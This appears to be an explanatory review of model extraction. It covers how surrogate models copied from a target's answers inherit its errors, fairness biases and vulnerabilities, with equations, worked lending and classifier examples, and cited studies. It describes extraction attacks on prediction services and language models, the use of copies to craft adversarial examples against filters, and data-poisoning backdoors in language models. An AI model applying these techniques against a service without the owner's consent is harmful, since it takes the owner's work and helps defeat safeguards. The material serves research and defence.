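# Inherited Biases and Vulnerabilities in Extracted Surrogate Models

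## What is an extracted surrogate model, and what does it copy?

Model extraction means building a working copy of a machine learning model from its answers alone. The copier sends the model many inputs, records the answers, and trains a second model to reproduce them. The original model is called the target (many papers write "victim" or "teacher"), and the copy is called the surrogate, substitute, student or extracted model. The copier does not need access to the target's code, training data or weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

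A surrogate learns from the target's answers, including the wrong ones. It may inherit the target's biases, which are systematic patterns in the output that the owner or users would not want. For example, a credit model may reject applicants from one group more often than applicants from another group with the same record. The surrogate may also inherit vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that let someone make the model err, break its rules or reveal private data. Many classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies them.

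Distillation is an ordinary, permitted use of the same technique. An engineer trains one model on another's outputs, usually to get a small model that does most of what a large one does. In extraction, the target's owner has not agreed to this. Security researchers classify extraction differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US standards agency NIST, puts it under privacy compromises, next to the reconstruction of training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) gives it a class of its own and stresses that a copy makes further attacks easier, including recovering training data and crafting adversarial examples.

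### How extraction works

Extraction takes four steps. The copier chooses inputs, sends them to the target, records the answers, and trains the surrogate on the resulting pairs. Write f for the target, g for the surrogate and x₁ to x_N for the inputs. Training then looks for the g that makes

L(g(x₁), f(x₁)) + … + L(g(x_N), f(x_N))

as small as possible, where the loss L is a number that grows as the two answers move apart. The correct answers appear nowhere in this sum.

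How closely a surrogate matches its target depends a good deal on the inputs used to query the target. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) used at most 45,000 queries to copy classifiers that sort small photographs into ten classes. One kind of surrogate gave the same label as its target on 95.4% of test images when the queries came from the same data set as the target's training data. Agreement was 91.8% when the queries came from a related but harder collection, and 74.0% when they came from an image generator.

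The quality of the surrogate also depends on the form of the target's answers. A hard label is only the target's final answer, while a soft label is its full set of probabilities. For a picture of a wolf, the hard label might be "dog" and the soft label dog 55%, wolf 43%, fox 2%. From the soft label, the copier can learn that the picture lies close to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the model switches from one answer to another. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of image classifiers, and every study that compared the two forms got better surrogates from soft labels. Explanations can reveal still more. Some services tell a refused loan applicant which changes would have earned approval, which gives the copier a point on the other side of the boundary. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used such explanations to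 build faithful copies of income, reoffending and credit models with few queries.

For the last step, the copier usually takes a base model that someone has already pretrained on a large general dataset and trains it further on the target's answers. The target often has its own base model.

The founding study of the field is *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), in which Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues attacked the prediction services of Amazon and BigML. Their targets were models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. For logistic regression, a simple model that weighs d input features, the service returned a confidence p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + β)), where the weights w and the offset β are secret. Taking ln(p/(1 − p)) gives w·x + β, so each query supplies one linear equation, and d + 1 queries are enough to solve for the d + 1 unknowns. On Amazon's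 service, they rebuilt a model of census incomes in two and a half minutes with 1,485 queries, and the copy matched the target on every tested input. Extracting a decision tree from BigML took 4,013 queries and 35 minutes. When they used only the predicted labels, without confidences, they could still match several types of model on more than 99% of the input space, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries.

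### Copying a language model

*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) judges it impractical to recover all the weights of a model with billions of parameters, although researchers have recovered one part of some production models, the projection layers, through queries (*DistillGuard*, 2026). Copiers instead imitate the model's behaviour. According to *SODA* (2026), anyone who distils GPT-5 or Claude sees generated text but no probabilities, so the dominant method is to fine-tune a pretrained model on the target's written answers. Zhao and colleagues record allegations that some developers have built competing models this way. Reports of large campaigns followed in 2026.

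*Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares six extraction methods under matched conditions. Each method used 1,000 queries to a target Llama model with 70 billion parameters to train a surrogate that started from a Llama model with 8 billion. The researchers measured how many test questions the surrogate got right and how closely its text resembled the target's on open-ended prompts, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is roughly the resemblance of unrelated texts. Plain fine-tuning on the target's full responses scored 61.1% on the questions and 0.337 on resemblance. A method that strips each response down to the bare answer before training scored almost the same on the questions, 61.05%, but only 0.073 on resemblance. More queries did not reliably help, and the resemblance from plain fine-tuning fell sharply at 10,000.

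Similar wording is a loose measure of copying, since two models can phrase things alike and make different mistakes. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) proposes a stricter measure. A surrogate matches its target if no tester from a given class, with a fixed number of queries and a fixed amount of computation, can tell their answers apart with an advantage greater than some small ε. In trials on pairs of Qwen and Llama models, distillation made the target harder, but not impossible, to identify.

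### Three goals

Whether a copy is good depends on the copier's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) sets out three goals: task accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence.

Accuracy is how often a model gives the right answer. A copier who wants accuracy tries to maximise the probability that the surrogate's answer g(x) equals the true answer y. The motive is usually money, because the copier gets a good model without paying to collect data and design one, or stops paying the target's owner for every query. This copier has no reason to reproduce the target's mistakes, since a surrogate that corrects them is a better product.

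Fidelity is how often the surrogate gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. The copier maximises the probability that g(x) = f(x) over the inputs of interest. Jagielski and colleagues call the motive reconnaissance. An attacker who wants to get past a spam filter can work out adversarial examples on a faithful copy, whose weights are visible, before trying them on the real filter. Such a copy is useful to the extent that it fails where the target fails. Fairness auditors can also want fidelity. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe auditors who rebuild a model that they can only query, and then measure on the copy how differently it treats different groups. Ajarra and Basu think this wasteful and a risk to the owner's confidentiality, but an auditor who works this way needs the copy to keep the target's bias.

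Functional equivalence is the extreme case, in which g(x) = f(x) for every input. It would let an attacker rely on the copy even for unusual inputs that nobody tested, and examine its internal representations for attributes the owner never meant to encode. Two models can be functionally equivalent even if their weights differ. In many networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves every output unchanged.

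Jagielski and colleagues achieved functional equivalence for small networks with one hidden layer by calculating the weights directly from high-precision outputs. They also proved that functional equivalence would take an exponential number of queries for some networks. Training a copy on the target's answers does not achieve it. In a test on pictures of clothing, trained copies agreed with the target on about 93.4% of test images, and on 93.7% when they reused the target's random seeds. Without shared seeds, agreement was 67% on adversarial examples and 60% on random noise. A fidelity figure therefore applies to the kind of inputs it was measured on and may be far too high for others.

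### A worked example

Accuracy and fidelity measure different things once the target makes mistakes. Suppose the target gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right and 100 wrong. Surrogate A, which learned from the target's outputs, repeats 80 of the 100 errors with the same wrong label, gets the other 20 right, and adds 20 errors of its own. Model B is independent, meaning it does the same task but never learned from the target's outputs. It repeats 10 of the target's errors, gets the other 90 right, and adds 90 errors of its own.

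| Out of 1,000 inputs | Surrogate A | Independent model B |
|---|---|---|
| Same right answer as the target | 880 | 810 |
| Same wrong answer as the target | 80 | 10 |
| Target wrong, this model right | 20 | 90 |
| Target right, this model wrong | 20 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Fidelity | 96% | 82% |

A and B have the same test scores. The inherited errors show up in fidelity, but the gap looks smaller than it is because most of the agreement is on right answers. Two models that are each 90% accurate must agree on at least 800 of the 1,000 inputs, even if they share no errors, so B's fidelity is close to the lowest possible value.

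Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that separates coincidence from a real connection. If two models err at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they err together at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

With both rates at 0.1, this comes to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The 10 errors that B has in common with the target are what ρ = 0 predicts, that is, pure chance. The 80 errors of A require a correlation of about 0.78. (This treats the task as a yes-or-no question. With more labels to choose from, chance would produce even fewer identical wrong answers.)

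Real surrogates may repeat fewer errors than A does. Oliynyk and colleagues counted right and wrong answers separately for three targets, each with a surrogate of the same architecture. The surrogates reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' right answers, but only 44%, 21% and 51% of the wrong ones. In the 21% case, the surrogate was more accurate than its target (96.7% against 93.6%), probably because it started from a pretrained base model and the target did not. Even 21% is well above the roughly 3% expected by chance from a model with so few errors, though some of the excess must come from images that are hard for any classifier.

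Models treated as independent are usually less independent than B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. A claim of inheritance therefore requires agreement above this higher baseline, not just above chance.

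### Four ways to share a flaw

Two models can share a flaw because one imitates the other's outputs, because they have training data or a base model in common, or because someone deliberately planted it, so the shared flaw alone does not show where it came from.

Extraction lets a surrogate inherit the target's errors and biases by imitation. When the target gives a wrong or slanted answer, the copier records it and trains the surrogate on it. Training on correct answers instead would prevent this kind of inheritance.

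Models trained on the same data can share errors without any contact between them. If thousands of web pages repeat a false belief or a stereotype, two models trained on those pages may both learn it. Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide, even across companies and architectures. Common training data could explain part of this, but matching outputs cannot prove that it does. In one unusual case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

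The evidence is more direct for models that share a base model. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two base models on each of two instruction datasets, three times per combination, and measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". Models with the same base had more similar bias patterns than models that shared only fine-tuning data. Vulnerability to attack may also be inherited from the base model. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examines how well adversarial examples transfer between image models that share a pretrained base.

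This complicates extraction experiments, because target and surrogate often have related origins. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, for example, both were Llama models, so any flaw they shared could have existed before the first query. One remedy is to compare the two models before and after the surrogate trains on the target's answers, as *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* does, so that resemblance that existed before training is not attributed to imitation.

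Finally, someone may put the flaw there on purpose. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, and an attacker can plant one by slipping documents into the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly changes with the size of the model or its data set. If those documents are on public web pages, several developers may collect them, so two models can have the same backdoor even though neither is a copy of the other. A target's owner can also plant a faint statistical signal in its answers, so that they can later recognise a surrogate trained on those answers. Liu and colleagues tested some defences of this kind, but the signal did not consistently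 survive the training.

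## Why does copying a model's answers copy its mistakes?

The training loss measures only how far the surrogate's answers are from the target's, so it doesn't distinguish the target's wrong answers from its right ones. If the surrogate has enough capacity and data, and training fits it perfectly, it gives the same answers as the target, including the mistakes. Real surrogates don't match the target perfectly, which affects how many mistakes they inherit and which ones.

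### The two losses

Suppose a classifier chooses among K labels. Write f_k(x) for the probability that the target gives to label k on input x, and g_k(x) for the surrogate's probability. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. Ordinary training minimises the average, over the training inputs, of

−ln g_y(x),

where y is the true label. Extraction from soft labels minimises the average, over the queried inputs, of

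−[f₁(x) ln g₁(x) + … + f_K(x) ln g_K(x)].

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) writes the two losses in the same form, with a weight on each label. Ordinary training gives the true label a weight of 1 and all the others 0, while extraction uses the target's probabilities as the weights.

To find the minimum of the second loss, subtract the same expression with f in place of g. This term does not depend on the surrogate, so removing it leaves the best g unchanged. What remains is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

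f₁ ln(f₁/g₁) + … + f_K ln(f_K/g_K).

For any positive t, ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = g_k/f_k in each term shows that the negative of the divergence is at most (g₁ − f₁) + … + (g_K − f_K), which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. So the divergence is never negative, and is zero only if g_k = f_k for every label. The best surrogate therefore gives the target's probabilities on every queried input. By the same argument, the best model in ordinary training, with plenty of data, gives the true frequency of each label.

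Extraction penalises a surrogate for correcting the target. In the earlier example, the target assigns a picture of a wolf probabilities of 55% for dog, 43% for wolf and 2% for fox. A surrogate that copies these probabilities has an extraction loss of 0.77, while a better surrogate that assigns 90% to wolf, 8% to dog and 2% to fox has a loss of 1.51. Under ordinary training on the true label, the first surrogate has a loss of 0.84 and the second has a loss of 0.11.

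Engineers who distil a model with permission often have true labels too, and combine the loss on those labels with the loss on the target's probabilities. If the true label has weight a and the target's probabilities have weight 1 − a, the best surrogate outputs the average of the two with those weights. For the wolf picture, a = 0.1 leaves dog just ahead, and a = 0.2 puts wolf ahead by 54% to 44%. If the target had given dog 95% and wolf 5%, the true label would need almost half the weight to correct the error. True labels therefore need less weight to correct the target's low-confidence errors than its high-confidence ones.

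A low imitation loss does not show whether a surrogate has inherited its target's errors. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, proved this for a simple case in which three small networks serve as the true rule, the target and the surrogate. The true rule depends on a factor that the target cannot represent, and a number δ sets how strongly. The surrogate's distance from the target does not change with δ, because the missing factor does not affect the target's answers and so does not affect training. The surrogate's distance from the true rule rises with δ, and it rises faster when the rule is more complex. Hara and Hino contrast this with earlier models in which the target's errors were random. In those models, a surrogate could get closer to the truth than its target because random errors can average out over many queries, whereas systematic errors,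 which include most of what people mean by bias, do not.

More data does not necessarily help either. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Iterative Calibration and Learning*, study a simplified mathematical model of text generation in which the questions that matter differ from those whose answers can be checked. They construct a case in which a surrogate that matches a biased target stays a fixed distance from the best possible surrogate even with unlimited data, although the target outperforms every surrogate of the available kind. Their remedy uses a checker, separate from the target, to score answers to the questions that can be checked.

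### A lending example

Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant with probability σ(2x − 1.5z), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Here x is income on some scale, and z is 1 for applicants from a certain postcode and 0 for everyone else. The postcode should not matter, but the model has learned to penalize it. Someone copying the model guesses that it has the form σ(b + ux + vz) and wants to find b, u and v. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on logistic regression finds them with three queries.

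| Query (x, z) | Probability returned | ln(p/(1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | b = 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0.88 | 2 | u = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.18 | −1.5 | v = −1.5 |

At x = 1, the surrogate approves applicants from the postcode with probability 0.62 and applicants from elsewhere with probability 0.88, exactly as the target does. The copier doesn't need to know that the model is biased, or even what z stands for.

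Now suppose the service returns only a hard label, "approve" when the probability is at least 0.5 and "refuse" otherwise. The two applicants at x = 1 both get "approve", so comparing them reveals no bias. The postcode changes the decision only for incomes from 0 up to 0.75. If the copier knows that the income cut-off for the postcode lies between 0 and 1, seven queries, each halving the interval, will locate it to within 0.01. But no number of hard labels can show how large the gap in probability is. The models σ(2x − 1.5z) and σ(20x − 15z) give the same hard label to every applicant, but at x = 1 the second gives both groups an approval probability above 99%.

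Soft labels thus carry information about errors of degree, such as a lowered score or misplaced confidence, even when the target's final answer is right. However, they do not always pass on more wrong answers than hard labels. For the wolf picture, the hard label "dog" trains the surrogate towards complete confidence in the wrong answer, while the soft label also passes on the target's uncertainty.

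The choice of queries matters as much as the form of the answers. If every query has z = 0, the term vz vanishes from every equation, and any value of v fits equally well. Gradient descent, which adjusts each weight step by step to reduce the loss, changes v in proportion to z, so v stays at its starting value. A surrogate that starts with v = 0 therefore treats the two groups alike, while one that starts from a base model biased against the postcode keeps that bias, regardless of how the target treats the postcode.

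A surrogate may inherit only part of a flaw that the queries rarely reach. Nagarajan and colleagues analysed gradient descent for linear regression. By their equations, a surrogate trained for a time t acquires a share 1 − e^(−λt) of the target's weight in a given direction, where λ is larger the more the inputs vary in that direction. Suppose λ is 1 for income and 0.05 for the postcode, which few queries include. At t = 20, the surrogate has practically all of the income weight but only 63% of the postcode weight. They saw the same preference for dominant directions in small neural networks, so stopping a surrogate's training early might weaken a bias that depends on a rare feature.

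### Surrogates that do not match their targets

The derivation assumes that training finds the minimum of the loss. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, found that it often does not. They trained surrogates on the target's probabilities alone. In many of their tests, the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, so the target's own weights would have given a perfect match.

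An experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits matched the theory. The target was trained on only 200 images, so its test accuracy was 84% to 86%. Surrogates trained on the target's answers for several hundred thousand images agreed with it on more than 99% of the test images. Since the target was wrong on at least 14% of the test images and each surrogate disagreed with it on less than 1%, each surrogate must have repeated more than nine-tenths of the target's mistakes.

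Larger networks behaved differently. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, a ResNet-56 surrogate agreed with a target of the same architecture on fewer than 80% of test images, even after the researchers added 50,000 synthetic images to the queries. When the target was a group of five such networks, the best way of varying the training images brought agreement to 86%. Surrogates of a different target often agreed with the original target nearly as well, so much of this agreement was not specific to the target being copied.

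Stanton and colleagues then looked for the cause. Larger surrogates and images the target had never seen barely helped. The surrogate did not match the target even on its own training images. For a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on those images was 78.95% after 300 passes through the data and 83.3% after 5,000. Finally, they started the surrogate at different points along the path from random weights to the target's finished weights. When it started a quarter of the way or less, training settled on a poor solution. At 37.5% of the way, agreement rose to nearly 100%. So a perfect copy exists, but gradient descent does not reach it from an ordinary starting point. A copier has no access to the target's finished weights, but if the target is a lightly adjusted version of a public base model, starting from the same base might be close enough.

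Imperfect copying sometimes improved the surrogate. In the ResNet-56 test, surrogates trained on a small set of images were more accurate than their target, and their accuracy fell as extra images made their answers more like the target's. A surrogate can be more accurate than its target only if it fails to copy some of the target's mistakes.

In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of training data and compared each surrogate with an identical network trained on true labels. As in the 2021 study, fidelity never reached 100%. But the surrogates that gained most in fidelity over the comparison network also tended to gain most in accuracy, a strong correlation that the 2021 study had not found. The link looks weaker in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that distillation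 made the surrogate's reasoning more like the target's than plain fine-tuning did, but the resemblance had no statistically significant correlation with performance.

Neither result shows whether the extra agreement falls on right or wrong answers. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) measured agreement on right and wrong answers separately, across 4,189 models for images, sound and text. The surrogates learned from a blend of true labels and the target's probabilities. One set of control models learned from true labels alone. Another learned from the same blend, but with the target's probabilities replaced by a uniform distribution, which carries no information.

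The surrogates often resembled the target only slightly more than the controls did, and the uniform controls frequently had the best accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is poor evidence that anything passed from target to surrogate. But where the transfer was substantial, agreement with the target often rose more on its wrong answers than on its right ones. This imbalance grew as the target's probabilities were given more weight in the loss. Every surrogate was also trained on some true labels, which most copiers lack, so extraction could well pass on more errors than Mason-Williams and colleagues measured.

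This is compatible with the finding of Oliynyk and colleagues that surrogates reproduce a target's right answers far more reliably than its wrong ones, because the two studies measure different things. Models that learn the same task agree on most right answers without any copying, so copying can increase that agreement only slightly. In the worked example, surrogate A repeats 98% of the target's right answers and the independent model B repeats 90%, a difference of 8 percentage points. For wrong answers the figures are 80% and 10%, a difference of 70 points. Copying can thus have its largest effect on errors even when the surrogate reproduces right answers more reliably.

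When imitation fails, a surrogate also makes mistakes of its own. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to be hard to distil by rewarding answers to which a smaller model would assign low probability. On one set of maths problems, the altered Gemma model still solved 65%. A smaller Gemma model solved 41% before learning from it and 17% afterwards, whereas learning from the unaltered model raised its score to about 50%. Some of the surrogates trained on altered models reached a correct result, began to recheck it and switched to a wrong one. Given the same partial answers, the target kept the correct result in 89% to 95% of cases, so the surrogate had not inherited this mistake.

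The same study also shows how a surrogate can pick up errors from an unaltered target. The researchers sampled several answers from the surrogate to each question and checked whether the imitation loss favoured a wrong answer over a right one. It did so on 23% of questions for a Gemma target on the easier of two sets of maths problems, and on 66% for the largest Qwen target on a hard test of general knowledge. The rates for the two smaller Qwen targets on that test were slightly lower, at 60% and 62%, so a larger target does not always give better guidance. This training method needs the target's probabilities for text that the surrogate wrote, so it does not work on closed services.

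### The target as a labeller

Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that a copier who already has data similar to the target model's training data gets little from the target except labels, and could often get those elsewhere.

In the main experiment, the copier queries the target only with a random part of the target's own training data. The first target sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes with 95.54% accuracy. A surrogate built with 10% of the training data reached 79.21% accuracy, and one built with 50% reached 92.09%. The second target judges how two sentences relate (whether one follows from the other, for example) with 83.64% accuracy. Its surrogates reached 77.85% with 10% of the training data and 81.94% with 50%. The researchers then repeated the training with the target's probabilities, its hard labels, and the true labels from the original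 data set. The surrogates were almost equally accurate in all three cases and learned at about the same speed.

Queries unlike the training data helped most when the copier had little of that data. They improved the surrogate's accuracy by up to 50% when the copier had 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data, but by at most 1.4% when it had half. To explain why such queries help, Shafran and colleagues use a target whose decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. Any two points on the line determine it, even if they lie outside the region that matters. But if the boundary bends outside that region, points there reveal little about the part inside, and the copier needs six or ten points to trace the whole boundary. They tested the idea by altering real targets to give consistent but false answers to unfamiliar inputs. Extra queries then helped much less, and some surrogates did worse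 than they would have with no extra queries.

This evidence shows limits to what a copier gains from extraction, but it is weaker evidence about inherited mistakes, because the study measured accuracy rather than fidelity and so does not show whose errors the surrogates made. A target that mislabels inputs passes those mistakes on to the surrogate. In this experiment the target had few mistakes to pass on, because a classifier usually gets nearly all of its own training images right. Its hard labels for those images would be almost identical to the true ones, which probably explains much of the similarity between the three surrogates. A copier who queries the target with new or unusual inputs will collect more of its errors.

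More recent results show that a target's probabilities can be much more useful than true labels for training a surrogate when there are many classes and few images. Lanzillotta and colleagues trained surrogates on a tenth as many CIFAR-100 images as their targets were trained on. Surrogates trained on true labels reached 35% accuracy, and those trained on the target's probabilities reached 61%. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, the accuracies were 74% and 80%. With the full training set, the advantage shrank to about 2 percentage points on both datasets.

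A pretrained base model also makes extraction cheaper than Shafran and colleagues found. Oliynyk and colleagues started both the target and the surrogate from pretrained weights, and the surrogate reached 90% accuracy using only hard labels from 5,000 queries on CIFAR-10 images. Some of that accuracy came from the base model rather than the target.

### Which mistakes should pass on?

According to the theory described here, a surrogate should inherit more of the target's mistakes when it matches the target more closely, when the target returns more detailed answers, and when the queries include the inputs the target gets wrong.

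A surrogate's fidelity is less closely linked to copying the target's mistakes than it sounds. Oliynyk and colleagues report figures for different numbers of queries, from which we can calculate the share of the target's errors that each surrogate repeated. In these tests, the target and surrogate had the same architecture, and the copier saw only hard labels.

| Target | Fidelity, 5,000 queries | Fidelity, 45,000 queries | Errors repeated, 5,000 queries | Errors repeated, 45,000 queries |
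|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 73% | 91% | 38% | 44% |
| ResNet-34, trained from scratch | 87% | 94% | 30% | 21% |
| ResNet-34, pretrained | 91% | 97% | 50% | 51% |

Fidelity rose in every row, but the share of repeated errors rose clearly only for SimpleNet. It fell for the ResNet-34 trained from scratch, whose surrogate had the advantage of pretraining, and nearly all of the extra agreement in that case was on right answers. Overall fidelity is therefore a poor measure of inherited mistakes. Measuring them requires counting agreement on the target's errors separately and accounting for the errors that independent models share.

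Richer answers should matter most for flaws that shift a probability without changing the final decision, like the postcode penalty at x = 1. For flaws that do change the decision, hard labels are enough if the copier asks about the right cases. A language model's full written answer, if slanted, can also reveal much more than a single label.

A surrogate may look fair because the copier never asked about the group concerned, while another surrogate of the same target, built from different queries, may not. In the lending model, the postcode weight has no effect on answers with z = 0, so a surrogate trained only on those answers cannot learn that weight from them. The limit is less sharp in a large neural network, where the same weights affect answers on many subjects. Training on one topic can change behaviour on another, so a trait may pass to the surrogate even if no query is about it.

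## Which social and political biases pass to the surrogate?

To show that a surrogate inherited a bias, researchers need to run the same test on three models: the target, the surrogate, and a control that never learned from the target's answers. The control can be an identical network trained on true labels, or the surrogate's base model before imitation training. For instance, pro-Beijing answers from a surrogate of a Chinese model are weak evidence of inheritance without a control, because American models sometimes give them too. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) described research in which GPT-4o and Claude Opus came closer to Beijing's positions when they answered in Chinese instead of English.

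### A fair classifier that imitated an unfair one

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2023) tested whether a fair image classifier becomes unfair by imitating an unfair one. The classifiers labelled faces as male or female in FairFace, a collection of photographs of people from seven racial groups. The researchers trained the target on a subset of the training images whose racial mix was meant to make accuracy unequal across groups. They trained the surrogate and the control on another subset, whose mix was meant to make accuracy roughly equal. All three models were small networks of the same design, and the surrogate learned from both the true labels and the target's probabilities.

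The control treated the groups about equally. The target was more accurate on average but did relatively poorly at recognising faces from one group, which the study calls Race 3. The surrogate was more accurate than the control overall, but it became unfair because its accuracy improved less on Race 3 than on the other groups. The well-chosen training images did not prevent this, since the surrogate learned the bias from the probabilities that the target assigned to them.

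Ojha and colleagues explain the result geometrically. A linear target classifies an input x by the sign of its score z = w·x + b, and the distance from x to the decision boundary is |z| divided by the length of w. A control trained on true labels y = ±1 only needs parameters w′ and b′ that put each training point on the correct side, so that y(w′·x + b′) > 0, and many boundaries do that. The surrogate has to match the target's score at every point, so that w′·x + b′ = z. Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations to extract logistic regression models, and with enough independent points the only solution is w′ = w and b′ = b.

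With two features, the argument can be illustrated by drawing a circle around each training point, with a radius equal to the point's distance from the target's boundary. The surrogate's boundary has to touch every circle, which fixes its position even in regions where the copier has no points. If the target's boundary cuts through the points for one group's faces, the surrogate's boundary will too.

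Large networks are not linear, so the researchers tested the idea on handwritten digits. They trained the target on grey digits, digits on coloured backgrounds and digits pasted onto patches of photographs, but trained the surrogate and the control only on the grey ones. To compare two models, they measured how much the models' predictions overlapped across the plane through three random images, where 1 is complete overlap. For digits on coloured backgrounds, the control's overlap with the target was 0.416 and the surrogate's was 0.671. For digits on photographs, the figures were 0.469 and 0.587. Imitating the target on grey digits therefore moved the surrogate's boundary towards the target's on kinds of images absent from its training, though well short of a full match.

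Another test used a target trained to ignore changes in colour and brightness. This target gave the same label to 92.5% of photographs after such a change, compared with 71.3% for the control. The surrogate reached 82.1% without training on any altered pictures. Its score was considerably lower when the target lacked this training, so the effect came from this particular target and not from imitation in general. Transfer was weaker when the target and surrogate had very different designs.

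A surrogate can also end up more biased than its target. Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, studied shortcuts, cues that usually accompany the right answer without being a reason for it, such as the water behind a waterbird in a photo. The study measured bias as the gap between a model's accuracy on ordinary test data and its accuracy on cases where the shortcut misleads. It covered image and text models of several sizes, with and without training methods designed to reduce the bias.

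Surrogates often had wider gaps than their targets and, on average, wider gaps than controls trained without a target. Imitation improved accuracy on ordinary data but hardly changed it on the misleading cases. The face experiment showed the same pattern, with imitation mostly benefiting the groups that the target already handled well. A larger target did not reliably narrow the gap. For the smallest surrogates under ordinary training, using a target one size larger widened it from 6.5 to 8.1 points. The effects of bias-reducing training carried over best when the target and surrogate were similar in size.

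### Temperature and two measures of fairness

Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024) found in *What's Left After Distillation?* that imitation can make a surrogate fairer. They used two common metrics, and interpreting the first requires the second.

The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the highest rate of positive predictions in any group minus the lowest. The equalized odds difference (EOD) is the larger of the difference between groups in true positive rate (the share of real positives that the model finds) and the difference in false positive rate (the share of real negatives that it wrongly calls positive). Each metric is zero when a model is perfectly fair by that metric's definition.

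Suppose a classifier decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling.

| | Younger people | Older people |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 100 |
| Actually smiling | 60 | 40 |
| Smiling, and the model says so | 54 | 32 |
| Not smiling, but the model says smiling | 4 | 6 |

The model predicts a smile for 58% of the younger people and 38% of the older ones, so the DPD is 20 points. Its true positive rates are 54/60 = 90% and 32/40 = 80%, and its false positive rates are both 10%, so the EOD is 10 points. A model that made no mistakes would have an EOD of zero but the same DPD, because 60% of the younger people and 40% of the older ones are smiling, so a lower DPD is not always an improvement.

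Temperature is a setting that flattens the target's probabilities before the surrogate learns from them. If z_k is the target's raw score for label k, the probability at temperature T is

p_k = e^(z_k/T) / (e^(z₁/T) + … + e^(z_K/T)).

Ordinary prediction uses T = 1. For the wolf picture, the target's 55% dog, 43% wolf and 2% fox become 48%, 43% and 9% at T = 2, and 37%, 36% and 27% at T = 10. Training the surrogate at a higher temperature gives more weight to how the target ranks the unlikely labels. A copier can apply the temperature by raising each of the target's probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1, but not if the target returns only hard labels.

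Mohammadshahi and Ioannou weighted the imitation loss at 0.8 and the loss on the true labels at 0.2. They tested surrogates on detecting smiles in celebrity photographs, detecting toxic posts, and recognising artificial shapes, where the shapes' colour stood in for a demographic group. The table gives the metrics in percentage points, for surrogates trained at a temperature of T = 10 on the two image tasks and T = 9 on the posts.

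| Task and grouping | Metric | Target | Control | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles, by age | EOD | 4.69 | 6.11 | 4.98 |
| | DPD | 9.41 | 10.60 | 8.86 |
| Toxic posts, by gender | EOD | 1.63 | 4.79 | 1.28 |
| | DPD | 1.10 | 2.87 | 0.76 |
| Toxic posts, by race | EOD | 1.13 | 6.41 | 2.99 |
| | DPD | 1.64 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| Shapes, by colour | EOD | 0.00 | 2.81 | 1.01 |
| | DPD | 3.64 | 4.12 | 3.10 |

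In every row of Mohammadshahi and Ioannou's results, the surrogate and its target were both fairer than the control. This fits the face experiment by Ojha and colleagues, where the target was less fair than the control, because in both studies the surrogate moved from the control's behaviour towards the target's.

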